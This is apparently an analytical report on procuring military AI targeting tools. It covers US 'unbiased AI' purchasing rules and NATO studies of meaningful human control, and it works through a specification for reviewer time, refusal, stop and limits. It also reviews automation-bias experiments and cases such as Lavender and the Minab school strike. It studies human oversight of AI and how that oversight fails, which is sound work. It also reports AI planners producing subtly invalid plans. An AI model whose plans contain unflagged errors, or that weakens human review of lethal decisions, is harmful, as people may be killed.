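American purchasing staff now also meet "unbiased" in a different sense. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which applies two "Unbiased AI Principles" to large language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids it to manipulate its answers in favour of what the order calls ideological dogmas. Harper notes that the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

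*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum by Office of Management and Budget director Russell Vought, turned the order into purchasing rules. The memorandum, M-26-04, requires agencies to ask every vendor of a language model for an acceptable use policy; a summary card for the model, system or data; guidance for users; and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies may also ask for more, such as the results of bias tests, the instructions that shape the model's answers, and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. They should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the learned values inside the network. According to *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the memorandum does not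 prohibit any particular model.

The Pentagon's three templates for AI contracts apply these rules to its purchases. They came with a memo of 20 October 2026 from John Tenaglia, who heads the Pentagon's contracting policy. The templates help an office choose what to ask of vendors and supply clauses for the contract's statement of work. Tenaglia called compliance with the order and the OMB memorandum mandatory but let each part of the department tailor the language to the context and risk of a purchase.

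Under the contract wording, if the government disputes an answer and sends written notice of an apparent violation, the contractor has 15 business days to respond, MeriTalk reports. The guidance also covers subcontractors that help provide the AI. The compliance terms are meant to be "material", meaning a breach is serious enough to affect payment or justify ending the contract. Vought's memorandum reserves termination for vendors that refuse to correct a violation.

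It is unclear how much of this applies to command and control. Vought exempted national security systems, which federal statute defines to include those used for "command and control of military forces". He encouraged agencies to apply his principles to such systems where practicable, but referred them to other policies, including Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI. The Vanguard USA points out that Harper's account of the October memo doesn't make clear how the memo treats these systems. NSPM-11 ordered a policy for AI in national security systems, which may settle the matter. Crowell & Moring note that the president assigned the policy to OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body.

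### The case for the principles and the case against them

The administration argues that ideological training makes models less accurate. Trump's order cited an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Defense Secretary Hegseth applied the argument to the military in his January 2026 memorandum. He wrote that the department must not use models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with objective answers, and he made "model objectivity" a primary criterion for choosing products.

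Part of this is easy to defend, because a staff officer who asks whether a bridge can carry a tank needs the true answer or a warning that the reports conflict. Vought lets agencies ask about features such as source citations, which make a model's answers easier to check.

Critics of the requirement for model objectivity mostly object that nobody has defined the term. In *Tech leader*, Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accepts that armed forces need accurate outputs but says the requirement "conflates legitimate technical needs with political positioning". He asks what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to prioritise. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on Hegseth's memorandum, also criticises the criterion as undefined.

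Dalton's question is hard for a buyer to answer. Evaluators can check a model's answer about the bridge against an engineer's report, but they have nothing similar to check whether a fuel depot matters more than a radar, because that depends on the commander's plan. Two competent officers could rank them differently without either being ideological.

Other critics fear that officials will exploit the vague wording. EPIC, a privacy organisation, led a coalition that objected to similar wording in a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government. The coalition warned that undefined requirements would let officials decide for themselves which models comply, and could push developers to adapt their products to the politics of the administration in power. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa,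 2026) reports a more commercial concern, that officials could apply the broad language of the Pentagon's guidance unevenly and deter smaller contractors.

GSA partly backed down in its final clause, which mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and instead requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government still keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the change and said it reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Weeks later, the Pentagon based its templates on the principles that GSA had cut back.

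### What the guidance does about unequal error rates

The brigade's detector could satisfy both American principles and still wrongly flag three times as many civilian vehicles in the south as in the north. Nobody designed it to favour one district or express a political view. The neutrality principle mainly targets judgments that developers build in deliberately, while unequal error rates usually arise because nobody checked for them.

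The detector also falls outside the main rules because it is not a language model. Trump's order told OMB to prepare guidance on other kinds of AI, as the law firm McCarter & English (2026) explains. But Vought let agencies decide whether to extend the requirements to such systems, and his specific advice on other models concerns tools that generate images, voice or a mixture of media.

Vought's memorandum is more useful for a language model that summarises intercepted messages. The optional disclosures include benchmark scores for accuracy, and he says that comparisons across several languages will sometimes be necessary. Such a comparison could reveal, for example, that a model misreads 2 percent of messages in a national language and 6 percent in a minority one. However, his example of a bias test is a pair of prompts on politically oriented topics, which a vendor could pass without measuring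 how well its model understands the minority language.

The 15-day procedure is better suited to single wrong answers than to error rates that differ by district. An officer can send the contractor a paragraph that misstates a fact. But one wrongly flagged lorry in the south looks just like one in the north, and the difference in rates appears only when somebody counts hundreds of them by district. Fifteen business days is also three weeks, during which the brigade may be choosing targets every day.

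Under the guidance, a program office can still ask for more. It could use the same mechanisms to make a 3 percent ceiling on the false-positive rate in each district a material term, extend that term to the subcontractor that trained the detector, and require a response within two days. The contract should also let the brigade switch off automatic flagging in a district as soon as the tool exceeds the ceiling there. These clauses would be clearer with the phrase "false-positive rate by district" than with the word "bias", which a supplier could now reasonably take to mean political bias.

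## What must a person be able to see, decide and stop?

The targeting officer may spot a crane's hook in a new drone image. That saves the lorry only if the officer had time to ask for the image, may reject the entry without anyone's permission, and can withdraw it if the battery already has the coordinates. A promise of human control doesn't guarantee any of these conditions, so the brigade has to write each one into its specification.

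### NATO's study of human control

A group of specialists worked on these conditions for four years for NATO's Science and Technology Organization. Their report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025, and NATO released it on 14 January 2026. It distinguishes real-time control from control exercised beforehand, control by one person from control shared among several, and direct from indirect control.

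The group proposes 17 ways to secure meaningful human control, according to GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. They include design guidelines for engineers, measures of situational awareness and training for whole organisations, Nordic Defence Sector reports. The group recommends human-centred design, based on what users need to do, and considering control throughout a system's life. A "holistic bowtie model" shows how the methods interact, from the operator's machine up to organisations and societies.

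The group's main conclusion is that control is a property of the whole system of people, machines and organisations, so nobody can buy it as a feature. If a supplier delivers a reject button, for example, only the army can provide enough officers to use it.

Measures of situational awareness check whether operators know what is going on. A common method is to pause an exercise without warning, blank the screens and ask questions. The brigade might ask its officers which listed vehicle is closest to civilians, or whether the radar feed is still working. The score would show what they knew, but not whether they would have decided well. There is no agreed pass mark. The summary of an earlier NATO STO symposium called for "robust evaluation metrics" for human control.

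*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish for Britain's defence science laboratory, sets out six dimensions of control identified by an earlier NATO team. The person should have a free choice of actions, the ability to change the system's behaviour, and time to do so. They should also understand the situation, understand the system, and be able to predict what it will do. Each dimension is a matter of degree, so a buyer still has to decide how much of each is enough.

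### What to specify

The screen has to show information about the tool itself as well as the target. For weapons, the Department of Defense requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for example by showing which actions they must take and which the system will perform. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status. These rules are more concrete than the phrase they support, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping that phrase from 2012 without clarifying it.

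The directive expressly excludes systems that are not weapons, but the brigade could copy the interface rules. If the radar feed fails, a list based on drone video alone looks like a complete one unless the screen carries a warning. The warning should also reach people who never see the screen. The UK Ministry of Defence requires any document or image produced with AI to be labelled as such, which matters when the deputy who approves a strike sees only a briefing slide.

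**Time** is partly a matter of arithmetic:

minutes per entry = officers on shift × minutes each spends reviewing per hour ÷ entries per hour

If two officers each review for 50 minutes in the hour, they have two and a half minutes for each of 40 entries. If an update makes the detector more sensitive and the list grows to 80, they have 75 seconds for each. The formal procedure has not changed, because the officers still approve every strike. To protect review time, the brigade can cap the number of entries the tool sends to each officer. Forcing a delay before the approve button works would be a poorer safeguard, because an officer with 30 entries waiting would spend the delay reading the next one.

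Faster software does not necessarily give the officer more time. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon announced AI tools to turn intelligence into options for commanders more quickly. A headquarters could use the minutes it saves to review each target more closely or to process more targets. If the specification has no rule on how to use that time, superiors will probably press for more targets.

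**Authority to refuse** requires rules about rejection as well as a button for it. Rejecting an entry should take no more effort than approving it. If a rejection needs a written reason and an approval needs one click, tired officers will approve more. A rejection also has to stand unless the evidence changes. If the lorry can return to the top of the list ten minutes later on the same evidence, the officer has to catch the tool's mistake every time it reappears, and a single lapse lets it through. A commander may still overrule the officer, but the log should then record the commander's name.

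**Alternatives** to approving or rejecting an entry matter because an officer is often too unsure to do either. The screen should also let the officer hold the entry, request a new image or ask a scout to look. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on people overseeing an AI system, varied the actions participants could select. The available actions affected how long participants took to decide and how morally responsible they judged the overseer to be, but had no significant effect on how responsible they judged the developer to be. The responsibility scores are self-reported, so they don't measure who would deserve the blame.

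When software drafts whole plans, the person has to compare them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) defines "meaningful human deliberation" as the capacity to critically assess and compare AI-generated courses of action, with enough time and an awareness of the system's limits. A language model can easily produce three plans that differ only in detail, leaving a commander little to deliberate about. The brigade could require at least one option without a strike and let its planners add their own plan to the comparison.

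A **working stop** is harder to define for a tool that gives advice than for a weapon. The Department of Defense requires clear procedures for activating and deactivating a weapon's functions, and its "governable" principle, like NATO's, requires an off switch for all its AI. But switching off the brigade's tool may not be enough, because someone may already have copied an entry into a fire order. The guns use a separate system, so deleting the entry from the tool will not cancel the order. The stop procedure therefore has to include a person who calls the battery.

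The British duty to withdraw a misbehaving system assumes that the headquarters can carry on without it. If nobody in the brigade has searched drone video by eye for a year, the commander will hesitate to switch off the tool that does it, so the brigade should practise working without it.

**Limits** on the tool's use should be built into the software, because officers under pressure may forget a line in the manual. In Britain, project teams must have measures to constrain a system's behaviour, which may be by place, time or function. The brigade might restrict the list to its own area, drop any entry with no new evidence for 20 minutes, and allow only named vehicle types. "Rocket launcher" is a much safer category than "suspicious vehicle". Teams must also define and demonstrate how a system responds to reasonably foreseeable inputs outside its design. The tool should mark a vehicle unlike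 anything in its training data as unidentified, rather than give it the nearest military label.

JSP 936's section on human–AI teams covers human-centred design and the effects of AI on staff and their **training**. Trainers can start with its rule on dividing work between people and AI, because officers need to know which checks they still have to make themselves. Elsewhere, the directive makes a nominated person in each major part of the ministry responsible for ensuring that staff who work with AI are qualified for their role and for the kind of AI involved.

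The last of NATO's six dimensions is the ability to predict what the tool will do, which attending a course does not prove. The brigade could test it by showing officers 20 new scenes and asking how the tool will label each vehicle before they see its answer. Officers who expect the tool to mistake a crane for a launcher are ready to catch that error. Officers should repeat the test after a major update, because the tool may then make different mistakes.

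Finally, **named people** have to answer for the tool's use. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that a system's behaviour is not solely the operator's responsibility. It requires a named person to be ultimately responsible for each context of use, and named people to be responsible for contributing factors, such as the correctness of the training data. The brigade therefore needs to know who approved the detector's settings and who set the cap on entries, as well as who approved the strike.

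### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

An operator can control a system by approving each action, stopping an action under way, or setting limits before the system starts. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) describes a similar range, from systems that offer options for people to accept or reject, to systems that act without real-time authorisation.

| Form of control | If the operator does nothing | What the operator must do | What the supplier must provide |
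|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Nothing happens | Examine each case while the decision is still useful | Evidence for each case, a manageable queue, and a block on unapproved action |
| Veto during action | The action goes ahead | Keep watching, notice a problem and intervene in time | Early warning, a display of the time left, and a stop that works until the last moment |
| Limits set in advance | The system acts within its limits | Foresee the situations it may meet | Limits the system cannot exceed, and proof from tests that they hold |

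The difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto matters most when people are busy. Suppose an officer is called to the telephone and misses one in 20 of the system's proposed actions. Those actions wait if the system needs approval, but go ahead without anyone having looked at them if it can act unless vetoed. A buyer should therefore accept a veto in place of approval only where an unexamined action would do little harm.

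The brigade could use all three forms in one tool by setting the search area and vehicle types in advance, letting the tool redirect a drone for a closer look unless an officer objects within 30 seconds, and requiring approval for every nomination. A needless drone flight wastes fuel and may reveal the brigade's interest in a village, but it is much easier to put right than a strike. British teams would have to analyse separately how each mode affects people, including any mode they did not plan to use often.

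American policy does not require human approval. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the policy did not contain the phrase "human in the loop". According to NDTV, the revised targeting doctrine goes further and suggests that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

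Boardman and McNeish point out that nobody may be able to supervise a system in real time, because an enemy may cut communications, an incoming missile may leave too few seconds, or one operator may have too many systems to watch. Control then has to come from earlier decisions, made by people who have thought through the moral and legal contingencies. *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (2023), from the Dutch research institute TNO, adds that the AI needs goals consistent with those of the whole human–AI team and enough knowledge of its surroundings to reason about the effects of its actions. This demands a lot of a supplier, who would have to turn a legal term such as "excessive" into code.

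*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) treats control as something that several people exercise over a long period, partly beforehand and partly in real time, rather than at a single moment. It uses "team design patterns", which describe possible ways to organise people and machines, and applies some of its methods to a search-and-rescue task for soldiers and robots. A buyer could draw a similar pattern for its headquarters before writing any requirements, and might find, for example, that the officer meant to veto drone flights also approves nominations.

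*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing the idea of control with "command". It argues that demands for direct oversight and intervention conflict with the benefits of autonomy, and that the change could ease this tension. Commanders routinely set aims and leave the details to subordinates, but a subordinate who finds children beside the target can question the order, and will usually understand why it no longer makes sense. Software can do this only if somebody anticipated the situation, so the buyer still has to specify limits and a way to stop the system.

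### The brigade's requirement, written twice

A hurried project team might write:

> A trained operator shall exercise appropriate oversight of target nominations, with adequate information and time, and shall be able to override the system.

Nobody could object to this sentence, and almost any product would satisfy it. A testable version might read as follows, with invented numbers:

1. **Information.** The approve button stays inactive until the screen has displayed the newest image and its age, all other sources for the entry, the confidence figure, any failed sensor feeds, and known civilian sites within 300 metres. If the tool has no data on civilian sites, the screen says so.
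2. **Time.** The tool sends each officer no more than 20 entries an hour and holds the rest in a queue that the commander can see. An entry that nobody decides on within 30 minutes expires.
3. **Refusal.** An officer can reject an entry, hold it or request new evidence with no more steps than an approval takes, and without anyone's consent. The tool relists a rejected vehicle only on new evidence, which it highlights.
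4. **Stop.** Any officer on shift can halt nominations for one district or for the whole area within five seconds. The tool then lists every entry approved in the past hour, with the unit that received it.
5. **Limits.** The tool nominates only the vehicle types, and only in the area and period, that the commander has set. Only the commander or the deputy can change these settings, and the log records each change.
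6. **Trial.** Officers who have passed the prediction exercise review 200 entries at the maximum rate. They must reject at least 27 of the 30 planted errors and approve at least 150 of the 170 correct entries.

The requirement lists specific items instead of asking for "adequate information" because an evaluator can check whether an item is on the screen. The button stays inactive until the officer has had the evidence in view, though this can't make anyone read it. The screen also shows civilian sites because the ranking reflects only military importance.

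"Adequate time" has become a cap on the number of entries per hour. The brigade should set the cap by experiment. If officers catch 28 of 30 planted errors at 20 entries an hour but only 19 of 30 at 40 entries an hour, the cap should be closer to 20. The expiry rule determines what happens when nobody responds to an entry. Without it, an old entry could sit in the queue until somebody cleared the backlog by approving everything.

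Separate powers to refuse and to stop replace "override", because a product can offer one without the other. An officer who stops the tool can see from the list of recent approvals which units to call. The limits replace "appropriate", because that word would let each shift decide for itself where to use the tool.

The specification now defines "trained" and "oversight" by how well officers perform. The trial takes one officer ten hours at the maximum rate, so it also reproduces some of the tiredness of a real shift. The second threshold is needed because officers could catch all 30 errors by rejecting everything, which would make the tool useless to a headquarters. Specifying a trial does not show how well real reviewers will do under such conditions, but without one the buyer cannot test this.

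The supplier cannot meet all of these requirements alone. If the brigade puts one officer on a shift planned for two, the queue will grow and good entries will expire. The contract should therefore state the staffing both sides assumed, or the supplier will reasonably blame the brigade for a failed trial.

### Who takes the blame?

Critics fear that such lists make control look real on paper while the operator remains powerless. States at the UN talks have discussed this as "nominal human control". Boardman and McNeish describe it as including people who have too little agency to be responsible for what the system does, mainly to satisfy policy, or as a "moral crumple zone". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the second term by analogy with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest person absorbs the blame,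 which protects the system and those who built it.

The brigade's specification could make this worse. If a strike hit a bus, the log would show that the officer had every source on the screen, two and a half minutes to decide and a working reject button. The supplier could say that the product met its specification, and the ministry could say that a trained human had approved the target. Someone would have to count the log entries to find out that this was the officer's 180th of the shift, and the commander's complaint that morning about slow approvals would not be in the log at all.

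One remedy is to make a person's responsibility proportional to their ability and authority to control the system. *Meaningful human control*, a paper from the Dutch university TU Delft on properties that developers can build into AI systems, proposes this. The university's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* describes its researchers' effort to turn the philosophical idea of meaningful human control into something engineers can use. For the brigade, an inquiry based on the proposal would first establish whether the conditions in the specification held at the time. If someone had raised the cap to 60 entries an hour, the inquiry would then look first at that person.

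It also helps to name people further up the chain, as the British rules require. Boardman and McNeish present a framework by Verdiesen, de Sio and Dignum that sorts control measures into governance, socio-technical and technical layers, and by whether they apply before, during or after deployment. An inquiry could use this framework to find the decisions and omissions behind a bad strike, from the choice of training data to an unread report of an earlier failure. But if 15 people each hold a small share of responsibility, all of them may escape it. The British requirement to identify who is ultimately responsible guards against that if the person identified had the power to stop the tool's use.

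Boardman and McNeish also want ways for staff to report mistakes and any loss of human control. The brigade could add a button with which an officer records that a proper review is impossible because the queue is too long or the images are missing. Pressing it would hold the entry and alert the commander, who would have to slow the list, add staff or accept the risk in writing. Officers will use the button only if doing so does not harm their careers, which no supplier can guarantee. The brigade can at least have the tool count the reports and send the total outside the chain of command, so that an auditor notices if a headquarters has 5,000 approvals and no reports.

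## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

The brigade's specification assumes that trained officers can reject at least 27 of 30 planted errors. Automation bias could lead them to make two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, an officer follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on the crane lorry. In an error of omission, the officer misses something because the software raised no alert. The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to rely on it. An officer might dismiss a real launcher, which could then fire on a town.

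### Experiments with military tasks

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked each of 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify ten partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

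People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated probability of switching was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those with a modest background and 16 percent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to overconfidence from knowing a little. But some of those who switched were following correct advice. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, the average participant identified 2.65 aircraft out of five, which is barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

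Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring errors. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. Those are percentages of all trials, including those where the advice was correct. Using a model, the researchers estimated that cadets had about an 8 percent chance of following the advice when it was wrong, and the comparison group about 18 percent.

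The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make aversion by far the bigger problem. That figure is probably misleading, because the researchers seem to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The cadets did five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about four-ninths of them, or about 520 trials in total, and the researchers analysed 516. If so, a cadet who was right, learned that the AI agreed and kept the answer was counted as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

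A simulated drone mission produced a much worse result. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 people a rapid series of images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then showed one image again without its mark and asked which it had contained. After participants answered, a robot gave its own answer, which was random. It had warned them that it could be wrong, but when it disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58 percent of cases. Their first answers were right 72 percent of the time, but their accuracy fell to 54 percent when the robot disagreed.

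The difference between the two tasks probably explains much of the gap between 8 percent and 58 percent. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while participants in the drone experiment had only their memory of an image shown for less than a second. The drone participants were in a similar position to an officer whose tool shows a label but no picture.

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting tool and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. More detailed information closed this gap. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations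 also led to more thoughtful evaluations of the software's advice.

The study found no automation bias, and Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, criticizes legal scholars for often assuming it without evidence. He also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. One limitation that matters a lot to a buyer is that reluctance to approve strikes is not the same as skill at spotting wrong targets. An officer who distrusts every machine-made nomination equally will reject good nominations along with bad ones.

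Advice from people can be just as persuasive as advice from machines. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. They then faced a dilemma that traded soldiers' lives against civilians'. About 48 percent moved towards their adviser's recommendation to minimise total deaths, with almost no difference between robot and human advisers. Of the 30 who moved, 28 moved again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians instead. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the experiment does not measure errors. But it suggests that replacing the tool with a confident staff officer would not by itself make a commander's judgment independent.

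### What makes reviewers more careful

Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. Where experts did tasks close to their real work, the evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent. The brigade should therefore run its trial with its own targeting officers, because results from volunteers could make the tool look more dangerous than it is.

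The case for training is less certain. The West Point cadets had studied AI, but they also scored higher in practice, with 77 percent correct against 52 percent for the public, and they took the test three years later. They still followed less wrong advice after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but the study can't show that training was the reason.

The cadets also responded to how the adviser was described. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when it was described as having "extensive testing and training", and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues count this as good calibration, since people ought to rely more on a tested system. But the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the "tested" adviser was no better than the other. A supplier's assurance could affect a targeting officer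 in the same way, so the brigade should instead give its officers the error rates from its own trial.

Confidence in their own ability makes people rely less on advice, which is useful if they are right. In the nine-country study, people with a perfect practice score changed their answers in 18 percent of rounds with AI advice, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every practice aircraft wrong.

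Evidence on time pressure comes mainly from other fields. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but seemed to make its effects more severe. Unlike a tissue sample, however, a military target such as a lorry may move before the officer has finished examining it.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. The brigade's trial plants 30 errors among 200 entries. At 20 entries an hour, officers will meet an error about every 20 minutes, which may keep them more alert than they would be in service, where they might see one a day. A harder trial would hide three errors in a week of ordinary shifts, but the brigade would need many such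 weeks to estimate reliably what percentage of errors officers catch.

### Plans written by machines

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the 2025 DASH-2 experiment, the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as teams working without it, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. The official account on DoD ManTech says two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy "on par with human performance".

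Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the algorithms were about 400 times faster than human staff but that not all their plans would work, according to Breaking Defense (2025). He said people would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future to check them. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with the enthusiasm of the Air Force's press release.

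The official account also mentions a case in which 70 percent of the recommendations were valid and a single adjustment would have raised the share above 90 percent. If those rates applied to all 6,000 solutions, about 1,800 would be invalid before the adjustment and fewer than 600 after it. Nobody can compare 300 solutions to each problem, so software or a fixed rule would have to shorten the list, and the commander would choose only from what was left.

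DASH-3 had better results. AI systems produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent of those from the best system were viable and tactically valid, according to Nellis Air Force Base. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met that standard. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said the team had seen no hallucinations (invented or false output). Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

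These figures compare the best machine with typical human performance, and the Air Force was assessing its own project. A buyer would also want to know who judged the plans and whether the judges knew which ones came from software. Even a fair score of 97 percent would not show whether a commander could identify the other 3 percent. A commander could easily reject a plan that sends a tanker aircraft to the wrong country, but a plan that leaves the tanker ten minutes short of fuel is harder to catch because it looks like a good plan.

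### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. They describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The error spread partly because established practice favoured the automated settings.

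That practice matters because it went beyond one operator's lapse. Kahn and colleagues make the same point about current software, arguing that if procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers responsible for those procedures are at fault. A better screen would not have fixed this problem in a Patriot battery and would not fix it in the brigade.

Ignoring a machine can be dangerous. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Bode counts the shooting among the cases in which operators struggled with complex automation. Both readings could be true, since a crew that cannot follow what its system is doing may disbelieve it when it is right.

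### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Public evidence on Israel's systems comes mostly from unnamed sources. Sources told Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, has raised similar concerns about the pace of attacks. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its information systems are tools for analysts, who must independently check that each target is lawful.

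Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. That would shift responsibility to the commanders, because if they accept a lower probability that a man is a fighter, more civilians will die even if every reviewer follows the rules.

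No official inquiry appears to have published how many wrong nominations Israeli reviewers caught, or how many civilians died because of the ones they missed. Neither number can be inferred from the scale of civilian death and destruction in Gaza, which also depends on the choice of weapons, how much civilian harm commanders would accept and where fighters were.

Shereshevsky sees the number of targets as a deeper risk than mistaken targeting. He imagines a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. IHL permits but does not require attacks on lawful targets, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike them all. Without that limit, destruction could increase greatly even if reviewers caught every error.

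### Maven and the school at Minab

CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before the system existed. On that day, 28 February 2026, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at 168 or more, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), but other counts differ.

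Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. This is the main official finding made public, and it does not establish that AI caused the attack. The Pentagon has also investigated but has not released its report, so accounts of what went wrong depend on officials who spoke to journalists.

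Officials told Bloomberg that the Minab school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and that the main targeting database still listed the site as military. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to that database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The officials said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. They also mentioned a shortened timetable and cuts in civilian-protection staff. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

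In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials blamed the people who compile target lists and argued that AI might have prevented the strike by comparing old satellite images with new ones. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. The reporting so far does not show that it did.

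These accounts are compatible. People left a wrong record in the database, and other people may have assumed the software would flag it. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the staff made an error of omission. The West Point experiment could not test for this kind of error because every mistake it measured began with a recommendation. The crane lorry is an easier case, because a new image contradicts the tool's label. At Minab, any screen that relied on the main database would have repeated the mistake.

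The brigade's planted errors should therefore include sites with outdated records that the tool does not flag. Its officers also need a source of information independent of the tool, even if only a public map. A source told Bloomberg that, after the strike, Palantir built new software to re-examine intelligence and flag anything that would disqualify a target. A buyer can ask for this function before using a system in any strike.

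Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Humans may well have made the final decision at Minab. According to Military Times, Maven used the language model Claude to help rank targets and to draft a legal justification for each strike. A person who reads such a justification before making the final decision has to look elsewhere for reasons not to strike.

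### How long would each reviewer have?

Two figures often appear in accounts of Maven's productivity. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. The other figure, 1,000 decisions an hour, comes from *Building the Tech Coalition*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes the report as calling that rate the "ultimate goal", so it is an aim rather than a rate the corps had measured.

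If 20 people reviewed 1,000 recommendations an hour and shared them equally, each recommendation would get:

20 people × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 recommendations = 72 seconds

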